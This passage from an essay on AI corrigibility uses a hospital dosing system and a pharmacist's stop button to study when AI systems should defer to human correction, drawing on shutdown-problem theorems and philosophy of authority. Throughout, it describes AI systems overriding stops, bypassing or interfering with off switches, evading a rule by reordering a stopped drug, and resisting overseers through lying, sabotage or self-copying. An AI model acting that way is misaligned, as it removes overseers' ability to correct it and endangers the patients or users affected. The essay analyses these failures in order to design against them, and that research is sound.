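Carey shows how much damage a small mistake can do. A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on the human's preferences. The human knows which value is correct and tells the robot what to do. There is a 90% chance that the robot's programmers entered the payoffs correctly. Otherwise they made a sign error, and the robot thinks the risky action is worth 2 or 54.

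Since 2 and 54 are both more than 1, the faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the human says or it believes about her preferences. This loses 50 in 5% of all cases, an average loss of 2.5 over all cases. Even if every other case earned the maximum of 2, those gains would average only 1.9 over all cases, so the human loses on average however good her orders are.

An off switch doesn't help if the robot can decide whether to obey it, because the faulty robot still expects to do better by carrying on. If the robot has to obey the switch, the human can order the safe action first and a shutdown second. A working robot takes the safe action and earns 1. A faulty one ignores the first order but then has to shut down, which is worth 0. The average is 0.9.

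A faulty robot will bypass the switch if it can, and Carey tries two ways to prevent this. The first is to give the robot a large reward for shutting down, but then working robots shut down too, and nobody gains anything. The second is to give the robot a reward exactly equal to what it expects to lose by shutting down. This works if bypassing the switch has a small disadvantage for the robot, but fails if it has a small benefit, such as letting the robot reuse the switch's parts.

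The same mistake in the dose case would be to enter a severe reaction as +500 instead of −500. Before any stop, the system would value releasing the dose at 14.9. A stop from the pharmacist raises the chance of a reaction to 8.3%, which would raise that value to about 50.8. The system would correctly update its estimate of the risk but favor releasing the dose more strongly as a result, so better information from the pharmacist would make matters worse.

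The theorems in favour of deference don't rule this out. They assume that the robot reaches the correct probabilities for the human's preferences, and a robot with the wrong payoffs misinterprets what her orders reveal. Carey also finds a gap in the test that Milli and colleagues propose, in which the robot obeys for a while and checks whether its model can explain the orders. Suppose its programmers didn't distinguish a good action from a bad one, so the robot treats them as one action but always performs the bad version. It will predict the human's choices perfectly, pass the test, and then do the wrong thing indefinitely, which means it will never shut down if shutting down was the good action.

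Carey concludes that an off switch shouldn't depend on the rest of the system being free of serious errors, since people need it most when other safeguards have failed.

### How far the objection reaches

Russell thinks Yudkowsky's objection is based on a misunderstanding of the proposal to make machines uncertain about human preferences. The blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) records a short exchange between them (CHAI is Russell's research centre at Berkeley). Russell argues that a machine could become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had given every better goal a probability of zero. If they started it with a sensible list of possible goals, it would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing.

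This reply is right about where the danger comes from. If the true goal is on the list and the system learns as it should, staying on serves people better than shutting down, and by that measure there is nothing to fix. The harm in the care example came from the missing fourth goal, not from the learning. A commenter on *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* also concludes that learning everything causes trouble when the machine's model of people, or its list of what they might value, is wrong.

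But a mistake in the list is the kind people would want an off switch for. Yudkowsky replies to Russell that every learning rule anyone knows how to state would end up far from human values once the machine had gathered all the evidence worth gathering. The machine could still be uncertain by then, as long as it expected to lose more than it gained by gathering further evidence. The blog post suggests that the main disagreement is over whether a machine could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct.

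Russell adds that a machine whose final goal gave people 99.9% of what they could have had would probably still do far better for them than they would do on their own. That is plausible if the error has only small effects. It is less reassuring when a small coding error could have large effects, as in the case of Carey's robot, which has a single wrong sign.

Designers who make a machine uncertain therefore still have to find a learning procedure that eventually gives the right answer. The uncertainty only postpones when the answer has to be right. This criticism is limited, because people can use a long delay to improve the procedure, and a system with a narrow task may not need a perfect answer. As the LessWrong discussion notes, a household robot doesn't have to discover the ideal cleaning schedule as long as it cleans fairly regularly. Russell compares the approach to writing down a method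 for finding square roots instead of guessing the root of an enormous number. Yudkowsky agrees that a rule for learning human preferences is probably much simpler than a full description of them, but denies that anyone has such a rule. He says that a machine built with one still wouldn't let people switch it off, though they would have no need to.

Others think Yudkowsky is asking for too much. In the discussion of a forum post called *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, one participant argues that if people kept changing a rational learner's mind forever, it would eventually suspect that they were confused or dishonest. On this view, a good learner stops deferring only if people make unreasonable demands. If they have real grounds for alarm, it will notice that its model fits badly. When it sees something that its model treats as a one-in-a-billion coincidence,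 it should conclude that the model is missing a possibility and look for new ones.

The care example partly supports this. If the same pattern continued for 100 patients, the doctors would depart from the supposed goal 40 times, when the system expected about 10. On the system's assumptions, the chance of that many departures is far below one in a billion. A system that checked how well its model fitted would have good reason to stop and look for a fourth goal. But a system that only compared its three candidates with one another would become more confident with every ten patients. Even checking wouldn't help Carey's robot that can't tell two actions apart, because its predictions are never wrong.

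The forum post's author replies that corrigibility is meant to keep a machine correctable *despite* its designers' mistakes, and a machine that is correctable only if it learns well doesn't meet that description. The participant is probably right that unlimited deference can't come from uncertainty alone. But it can be achieved in another way, since Carey's robot with the compulsory switch stops however confident it is.

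### When the test results reach the system

The pharmacist's advantage in the dose case comes from knowing a fact about one patient, and a system can't remove that advantage through general learning. The next patient will have a new test result, and the pharmacist will again see it first. People's preferences can also change. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies an assistant that helps the same person over many rounds while her preferences change between rounds, so it can't learn them once and for all.

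But the hospital could quickly remove most of the pharmacist's advantage by sending laboratory results directly to the system. Suppose these results reveal nine in ten of the severe reactions that the record doesn't predict. Among 1,000 patients with records like this one, ten would react severely, and the system now withholds nine of those doses on its own. Of the 991 doses it would still release, one is dangerous, a risk of about 0.1%. At that risk, a pharmacist with a 10% error rate is no longer reliable enough to defer to, so the system now has reason to override the stops, even though the pharmacist is no worse at the job than before.

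If the results arrive correctly, the patients as a group are better off. But suppose the laboratory changes its file format, and positive results reach the system as blanks. The system treats a blank as a sign of low risk and puts the risk at 0.1%. The pharmacist reads the original result and presses stop. This raises the system's estimate only to about 0.9%, which is still below the break-even risk, so the system releases the dose. The pharmacist once again knows more than the system, but the system no longer has any reason to think so.

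More capable systems are likely to reach this position more often, as they read more of what their overseers read and get better at predicting what their overseers want. According to the forum post on corrigibility, if an agent consults an overseer only when it thinks the overseer knows more, the overseer will eventually become irrelevant. A system that defers only because its overseers know more will stop deferring when it *believes* they no longer do, even if they still do. If the hospital wants the stop button to work on the day the file format changes, it needs to give the system a reason to stop that doesn't depend on the system's own estimate of who knows more.

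## Accepting correction as a rule instead of judging each case

The hospital could give the system a rule that when a pharmacist stops a dose, it stays stopped until a pharmacist releases it. The system may ask for a reason, report what it knows and say that it disagrees, but it may not release the dose based on its own estimate of the risk. This rule still works on the day the laboratory changes its file format, because it doesn't depend on the system believing that the pharmacist knows more.

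Rules like this can look irrational because they require the system to comply even when it has good evidence that a particular stop is a mistake. Legal philosophers have long debated the same puzzle about people, whom governments expect to obey the law even when they think they know better.

### How a stop can replace the system's own weighing

In *The Problem of Authority*, Joseph Raz asks what could justify "subjecting one's will to that of another". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) explains, Raz starts from the idea that authorities should serve the people they direct, and that their directives should rest on reasons those people already have. Someone normally has authority over you if you are likely to act better on your own reasons by following their directives than by deciding for yourself. A directive then replaces some of your reasons instead of being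 one more to weigh.

Star and Delmas (2011), in *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority*, use a speed limit to illustrate following a rule instead of judging each case. A driver who treats the limit as binding doesn't try to work out the fastest safe speed for each stretch of road, and probably drives more safely in the long run than a driver who does.

The dose case seems to fit. The system already has reason not to injure the patient, and the pharmacist's stop is based on that reason. If the pharmacist is wrong 10% of the time, following every stop is worth 8.4 per dose, compared with 4.9 for releasing every dose. On Raz's account, the system therefore shouldn't weigh the reassuring record against the stop. The pharmacist has read the record too, so weighing it again could count the same evidence twice.

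A directive replaces only some reasons. A manager's instruction can replace an employee's view that another task would be more efficient, but perhaps not the fact that the assigned task is dangerous or immoral. Similarly, an order to stop could replace the system's estimate of the risk of a reaction to a drug, but not the fact that the patient will die without it. Raz also makes an exception where deciding for yourself matters more than deciding well. Government psychologists might choose better friends for you than you would, but you should still choose your own. A hospital system doesn't seem to lose anything by not choosing doses for itself.

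Heidi Hurd and other critics object that it can't be rational to ignore the facts of a particular case. A rule with exceptions also seems to require checking every case for an exception, which is the work the rule was supposed to save. Raz replies that people can watch for clear exceptions and ignore the rest.

This reply works better for people than for the hospital system, because a system that has misread its data, or has a sign error in its payoffs, may assign high confidence to the case for an exception. The hospital should therefore define the exceptions by something other than the system's confidence, such as a second pharmacist cancelling the stop.

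### Whether knowing more gives the pharmacist a right to obedience

Himma (2007), in *Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me*, doubts that people usually need to replace their own judgment with an expert's. They can often benefit from the expert's knowledge by giving the expert's directives great weight. Many patients with cancer or AIDS, for example, check their doctors' advice against recent research. They may nearly always follow the advice, but they haven't given up the right to decide.

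Himma allows for exceptions, saying it can make sense to give up your own judgment if you know that an adviser is infallible and sincere, or if you can't assess the advice and second-guessing it could be disastrous. The hospital system gives stops great weight when it applies Bayes' rule, which is enough as long as its starting estimate is sound. When positive test results arrive as blanks, the system still gives the stop its full weight and raises its estimate ninefold, but it releases the dose anyway. This looks like one of Himma's exceptions, but the system can't detect that.

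The other part of Himma's argument concerns rights. Suppose an adviser always tells you to do what morality requires. You must do what the adviser says, but only because morality already requires it. Similarly, Himma thinks that driving on the wrong side of the road is wrong because it endangers people who expect traffic to keep to the other side, not because it disobeys the authority that chose the side.

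By this reasoning, even a pharmacist who never made a mistake would have no right to be obeyed just for knowing more. If the system overrode a correct stop, it would wrong the patient, but ignoring the pharmacist would not be a further wrong.

The philosopher Stephen Darwall reaches a similar conclusion from a case that McBride (2011) examines in *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority*. You would save more successfully for retirement if you simply followed a financial expert's instructions, but you wouldn't have to answer to her if you ignored them. For Darwall, authority includes the standing to demand something and to hold people accountable if they don't do it, and superior knowledge doesn't provide that standing. In *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, Darwall (2011) calls better results a reason "of the wrong kind" for authority, just as the fact that a belief would make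 you happier is the wrong kind of reason to think it true.

Raz agrees that the expert has no authority over her client, but denies that the case is a counterexample. Once the client believes her recommendation, she no longer knows better than he does which fund to choose, so Raz's condition for authority isn't met. McBride finds two principles behind this reply. The first is that authority over a question disappears once both sides know the answer. The second is that a person is subject to an authority only if they can know that it knows better.

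Both principles cause problems for the stop button. If the system accepts that a dose is too dangerous, the pharmacist's stop has served only as good evidence. If the system cannot discover that the pharmacist knows better, as may be true when the results arrive as blanks, the pharmacist has no authority over it. Raz's account, applied to one stop at a time, therefore has the same gap as the argument from better information, which no longer applies once an agent has learned all it can, or thinks it has.

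Raz's clearest examples of authority are directives that coordinate people or settle where a vague boundary lies. A hospital needs coordination as well as knowledge. Suppose a doctor sees that the pharmacist has stopped a dose and orders a different drug, which is safe alone but dangerous when combined with the first. If the system then decides the stop was a false alarm and releases the original dose, the patient gets both. Even if the original dose would have been harmless by itself, the override would cause an injury. Everyone on the ward needs to be able to rely on a stopped dose staying stopped. Himma could accept this reason too, since it resembles the reason for keeping to the correct side of the road.

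Star and Delmas defend Raz by arguing that Darwall's idea of authority is too narrow. If a stranger shouts that the ice is giving way under your feet, you ought to pay attention even if you don't owe it to the stranger, and they think this is enough to make the warning authoritative. They also compare a life coach you have hired with a stranger who has secretly collected equally accurate information about you. A defender of Darwall could say that only the coach has authority, because you have no contract with the stranger. Star and Delmas answer that you have good grounds for trusting the coach and none for trusting the stranger.

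The pharmacist's job includes stopping doses, and their record gives the system grounds to trust them. A visitor who has seen the test result might deserve the system's attention, but has no assigned role.

On Darwall's view, the pharmacist's job could give them a claim to obedience. Someone who ignores a valid demand gives the person who made it grounds for complaint. But Darwall also requires that the person who receives the demand can recognise it as valid and act on it. Whether an AI system can do this is as uncertain as whether it can have obligations. If it can't, the pharmacist may still have a complaint against people. For example, a technician who secretly set the system to ignore stops would wrong the pharmacist by leaving them responsible for protecting patients without the means to do it.

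Raz's position on this question is less clear. Himma quotes Raz writing in 1986 that people owe legitimate authorities "a duty of obedience", which suggests that disobedience wrongs the authority. But in his 2010 reply to Darwall, Raz held that a directive can create a duty without giving anyone a matching right.

| View | Why the system should accept the stop | Does resisting wrong the pharmacist? |
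|---|---|---|
| Raz | Following stops serves the patient better than judging each one | Not necessarily, because the duty need not be owed to the pharmacist |
| Himma | The stop deserves great weight, and the patient has a claim not to be injured | Not merely because the pharmacist knows more |
| Darwall | The pharmacist's role gives standing to demand it | Yes, if the system is capable of being accountable |

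### How often an override has to be right

The patients' interests are a stronger argument for the rule. Overriding a false alarm gains 10, while overriding a correct stop loses 500. The break-even risk is still about 2%, so overriding helps patients on average only if more than 98% of the overridden stops are false alarms.

A system can be very accurate overall and still be wrong too often when it overrides a stop. One that predicted "no reaction" for every patient would be right 99% of the time. But if it overrode every stop on that basis, 9 of its 108 overrides (8.3%) would release a dangerous dose.

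A more selective system could meet the standard. Suppose an extra test correctly classifies 95% of both false alarms and correct stops, and the system overrides only the stops classified as false alarms. Among 1,000 patients, it would override about 94 of the 99 false alarms and, on average, 0.45 of the 9 correct stops, for a net gain of about 715. If the test were only 80% accurate, the net loss would be 108. The break-even accuracy is about 82%, so overriding could be justified, but the hospital needs to know how accurate the system's judgment is when a well-informed person disagrees with it.

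The system can't settle this by estimating its own reliability, because whatever has gone wrong may have affected that estimate too. When the laboratory's results arrive correctly and the remaining risk is 0.1%, overriding every stop from a pharmacist with a 10% error rate gains 5,490 over 10,000 doses. When the results arrive as blanks and the risk is really 1%, the same policy loses 35,100. Accepting every stop is therefore better if the chance of an unnoticed fault is above about 14%. A system that knew this chance could include it in its calculation, but its past data won't include examples of a new kind of fault.

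The hospital can test the system's judgment without putting patients at risk. It could have the system obey every stop but record which ones it would have overridden. Allergy tests could then show which of those doses would have caused a reaction. If about 150 of the recorded stops in a row turned out to be false alarms, the hospital could be 95% confident that fewer than 2% of the system's overrides would cancel correct stops. It might then relax the rule for that kind of dose. The result would apply only while the patients and the data stayed much the same, so a new file format would require a new test.

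### Values that nobody can check yet

A test like this works because everyone agrees that a severe reaction is bad and an allergy test can predict one. Nobody has a comparable test for whether an AI system has good values, and the system itself may be unable to detect the problem if its values are bad. Carey's robot with the sign error cannot detect that its payoffs are wrong. A hospital system trained on flawed examples might sincerely report that it wanted only to help patients, just as a system with good values would.

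This gives overseers a reason to want a working stop button regardless of who knows more about the patient. Even if the system had read every test result, the pharmacist and the hospital would still not know whether it was using them for the right purpose.

Anthropic relies on this reason in the constitution it published in January 2026 and uses to train its Claude models. It tells Claude that, during the current period of AI development, not undermining appropriate human oversight should generally take priority over Claude's broader ethical judgment. In a passage quoted in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, Anthropic says this is mainly because it worries that its efforts to give Claude good enough values will fail.

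A model with good values might be confident enough to want to continue after people told it to stop, but a model with bad values could be just as confident. If people can't tell the two apart, a policy of resisting when confident would protect both from correction, so a model that cares about people has reason to reject that policy.

Anthropic allows Claude to refuse to help with something it thinks is wrong. According to a passage Mowshowitz quotes in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Claude should be open about refusing, though it needn't give its reasons. It shouldn't deliberately do poor work while implying that it's doing its best. If overseers try to stop it, it shouldn't resist by lying, sabotage or copying itself to another computer.

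A hospital system that followed these principles could tell the pharmacist that the vial was preservative-free and that the stop looked like a mistake. It could refuse to release a dose it thought was dangerous, even if the pharmacist approved it. But it couldn't release a stopped dose or hide the stop from other staff. A dose would go ahead only if both allowed it, so either could block a dose the other had wrongly allowed.

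The priority on oversight covers only appropriate overseers. Someone who had stolen the pharmacist's password would not be one, even if the stops they ordered happened to protect patients. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses an example from the philosopher Thomas Christiano to show why good results aren't enough. George, an opponent of the Nazis, agrees to run a chemical weapons factory for them because he is worse at it than anyone else they could hire. Following their orders may be the best way for him to slow production, but it is hard to believe that this gives the Nazis legitimate authority over him.

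Under this limit, the system still has to judge who is entitled to stop it. A flawed system might decide too easily that the pharmacist was an impostor. The hospital can reduce this risk by settling in advance who may press the button and how the system should check.

Telling a system how to behave and giving it the relevant facts don't guarantee that it will behave that way. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in an essay written shortly before he joined Anthropic, points out that a machine can know what a concept like harmlessness means without being motivated by it.

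This matters in the dose case, where the pharmacist's explanation is supposed to change what the system does. The system might understand that the test came back positive, agree that releasing the dose would be dangerous, and release it anyway. A stop button is safer if it doesn't depend on persuading the system.

### Making deference a separate requirement

If an AI system lets overseers stop it only because doing so serves its other goals, a mistake in those goals can remove its reason to comply. Several researchers have therefore tried to make deference a separate requirement.

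Carlsmith argues that accepting correction as a rule leaves more room for mistakes in a machine's goals. If people let a powerful machine pursue its long-term goals with no way to correct it, those goals have to be almost exactly right. If the machine reliably avoids certain actions, such as resisting shutdown, its other motives can be somewhat wrong without causing a disaster. A hospital system that gave slightly too much weight to pain relief and too little to side effects would make some bad decisions, but doctors could stop and correct it.

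Carlsmith also describes how this could fail. A machine might avoid the forbidden action but get the same result another way. The hospital system might leave a stopped dose alone but reorder the drug under a new number. A machine might also follow the rule in every situation its designers tested and break it in a new one. Carlsmith thinks that relying on such refusals from smarter-than-human machines with strange motives would be extremely dangerous, though not necessarily hopeless.

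*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* restates the requirements for corrigibility that Soares and colleagues listed in 2015. These require an agent to leave the shutdown button alone, shut down when asked, make sure that any agents it builds accept shutdown, and otherwise pursue its normal goal.

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) explains why even the requirements about the button are hard to meet, using three theorems that hold under conditions that seem innocuous. Roughly, an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent people from pressing it, and one that prefers it pressed will try to get it pressed. An agent that distinguishes between outcomes well enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. The more patient an agent is, the more it will give up now to influence the button later. A hospital system that plans a month of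 treatment could therefore have a stronger incentive to interfere with the button than one that cares only about the next dose.

To be sure that an agent won't interfere with the button, designers have to break at least one of the theorems' conditions. Thornley finds no condition that is clearly both feasible to break in a useful agent and likely to help, and concludes that each needs closer study.

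The full ranking in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, which puts deference first, gives an agent five separate scores:

1. deferring to the human
2. keeping the off switch usable
3. telling the truth
4. avoiding effects that are hard to reverse
5. doing its task well

The AI earns +1 for deferring and −1 for acting without permission or switching itself off. These scores are weighted heavily enough that success at the task can never make up for failing to defer.

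In the dose case, suppose each point for deferring has a weight of 300, and ignore the three middle scores. Releasing the dose without waiting then carries a penalty of 600 compared with waiting. The best and worst outcomes for the patient differ by only 510, so the system always waits, however confident it is. It would wait even if someone had entered a severe reaction as +500 instead of −500, because it could then expect to gain at most 500 by not waiting.

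The design still depends on the deference score being correct. According to the paper, if the agent has learned its scores imperfectly, its chance of breaking one of the safety requirements stays below a limit that grows with the size of the errors. Small errors are therefore tolerable, but getting the sign of the deference score wrong would be a large error.

Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* describes a more ambitious aim, an agent that sees itself as its designers see it, as unfinished and possibly flawed. Such an agent would welcome outside correction. It could imagine building another machine while prone to errors itself, and ask how it would want that machine to respond to a stop. A hospital system that thought this way would want the new machine to accept the stop even when the machine was confident, because the confidence might come from its builder's mistake, and would then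 apply the same standard to itself.

Ordinary uncertainty doesn't produce this attitude, because an agent can average over the possibilities it knows about and then do whatever scores best. An agent with the attitude Arbital describes also accepts that its way of averaging may be mistaken. Nobody has turned this into a precise design. It would also be hard to test whether an agent that reasoned this way would still do so after becoming much more capable, so Arbital recommends the attitude only as a second line of defence behind specific safeguards.

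### When stopping does the harm

The main objection to any such rule is that it will sometimes make a well-informed system accept a harmful order. Suppose the system correctly reports that a vial is preservative-free, but the pharmacist misreads the report and refuses to release the dose. The patient then goes without a useful drug.

The usual reply, that stopping is safer than acting, is a good one for routine doses. In this case the patient loses 10, and another pharmacist can release the dose an hour later. If the system had overridden a correct stop, the patient would have lost 500, and nobody could have taken the drug back.

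The rule fails for an urgent antidote. Suppose a poisoned patient will suffer a harm of 300 without the antidote and will recover with it, which we count as 0. As before, there is a 1% chance of a severe reaction, worth −500. A stop from a pharmacist with a 10% error rate raises that chance to 8.3%, so giving the antidote is now worth about −42, while withholding it is worth −300. Withholding would be better only if the risk were above 60%, compared with about 2% for a routine dose.

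A system that ranked deference first would still accept the stop. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* proves that corrigibility and benefit to people are logically independent, so an agent can be perfectly corrigible and still do harm on average. The paper's guarantee that people will not be worse off on average also assumes that the human stops every action that looks worse than shutting down, and that shutting down is not harmful on average. The second assumption is false in the antidote case.

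Often the best solution is to change what the stop button does. If a program controls a ventilator, pressing stop could prevent it from changing the settings while keeping the air flowing and sounding an alarm to call a nurse. In the antidote case, pressing stop could make the system hand the syringe to a doctor, who would decide whether to use it. If the handover caused a delay that did 10 units of harm and the doctor decided correctly, a mistaken stop would do the patient 10 units of harm instead of 300. The people in charge could still take control from the system at any time.

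Timing can also make a stop harmful. Some treatments begin with a toxic drug and continue hours later with another drug that limits the damage. Stopping before the first drug is safe, but stopping between the two may be the worst choice. The system should tell the pharmacist this before the treatment starts. If it is told to stop between the two drugs, it could warn of the danger and ask for confirmation, provided that it accepts the answer.

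Sometimes nobody can take over in time. The hospital could let the system give emergency antidotes from a short list even after a stop, or let it override any stop it judged would cause serious harm. The broader exception would cover emergencies that nobody had thought to list, but a system with a fault or bad values might treat many ordinary situations as emergencies.

The payoffs allow a rough comparison of the two. In a real emergency like this one, overriding a stop gains about 258 on average. Each time the system mistakes a routine dose for an emergency and overrides a correct stop, it loses 500. The broader exception is therefore worth having only if the system makes fewer than about five such mistakes for every ten real emergencies. The hospital could estimate the rate with simulated cases, including routine ones designed to look like emergencies. Until it does, the short list is safer,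 because a fault in the system's judgment can't add anything to the list.

Even with these precautions, an unforeseen case may arise in which the system is right, nobody can take over, and someone dies because the system accepts the stop. A rule that allows such a death is easier to justify for a general-purpose agent whose values nobody can check than for a hospital system with a narrow task and a long record of tested decisions. After each harmful stop of the hospital system, the staff should reconsider the list.
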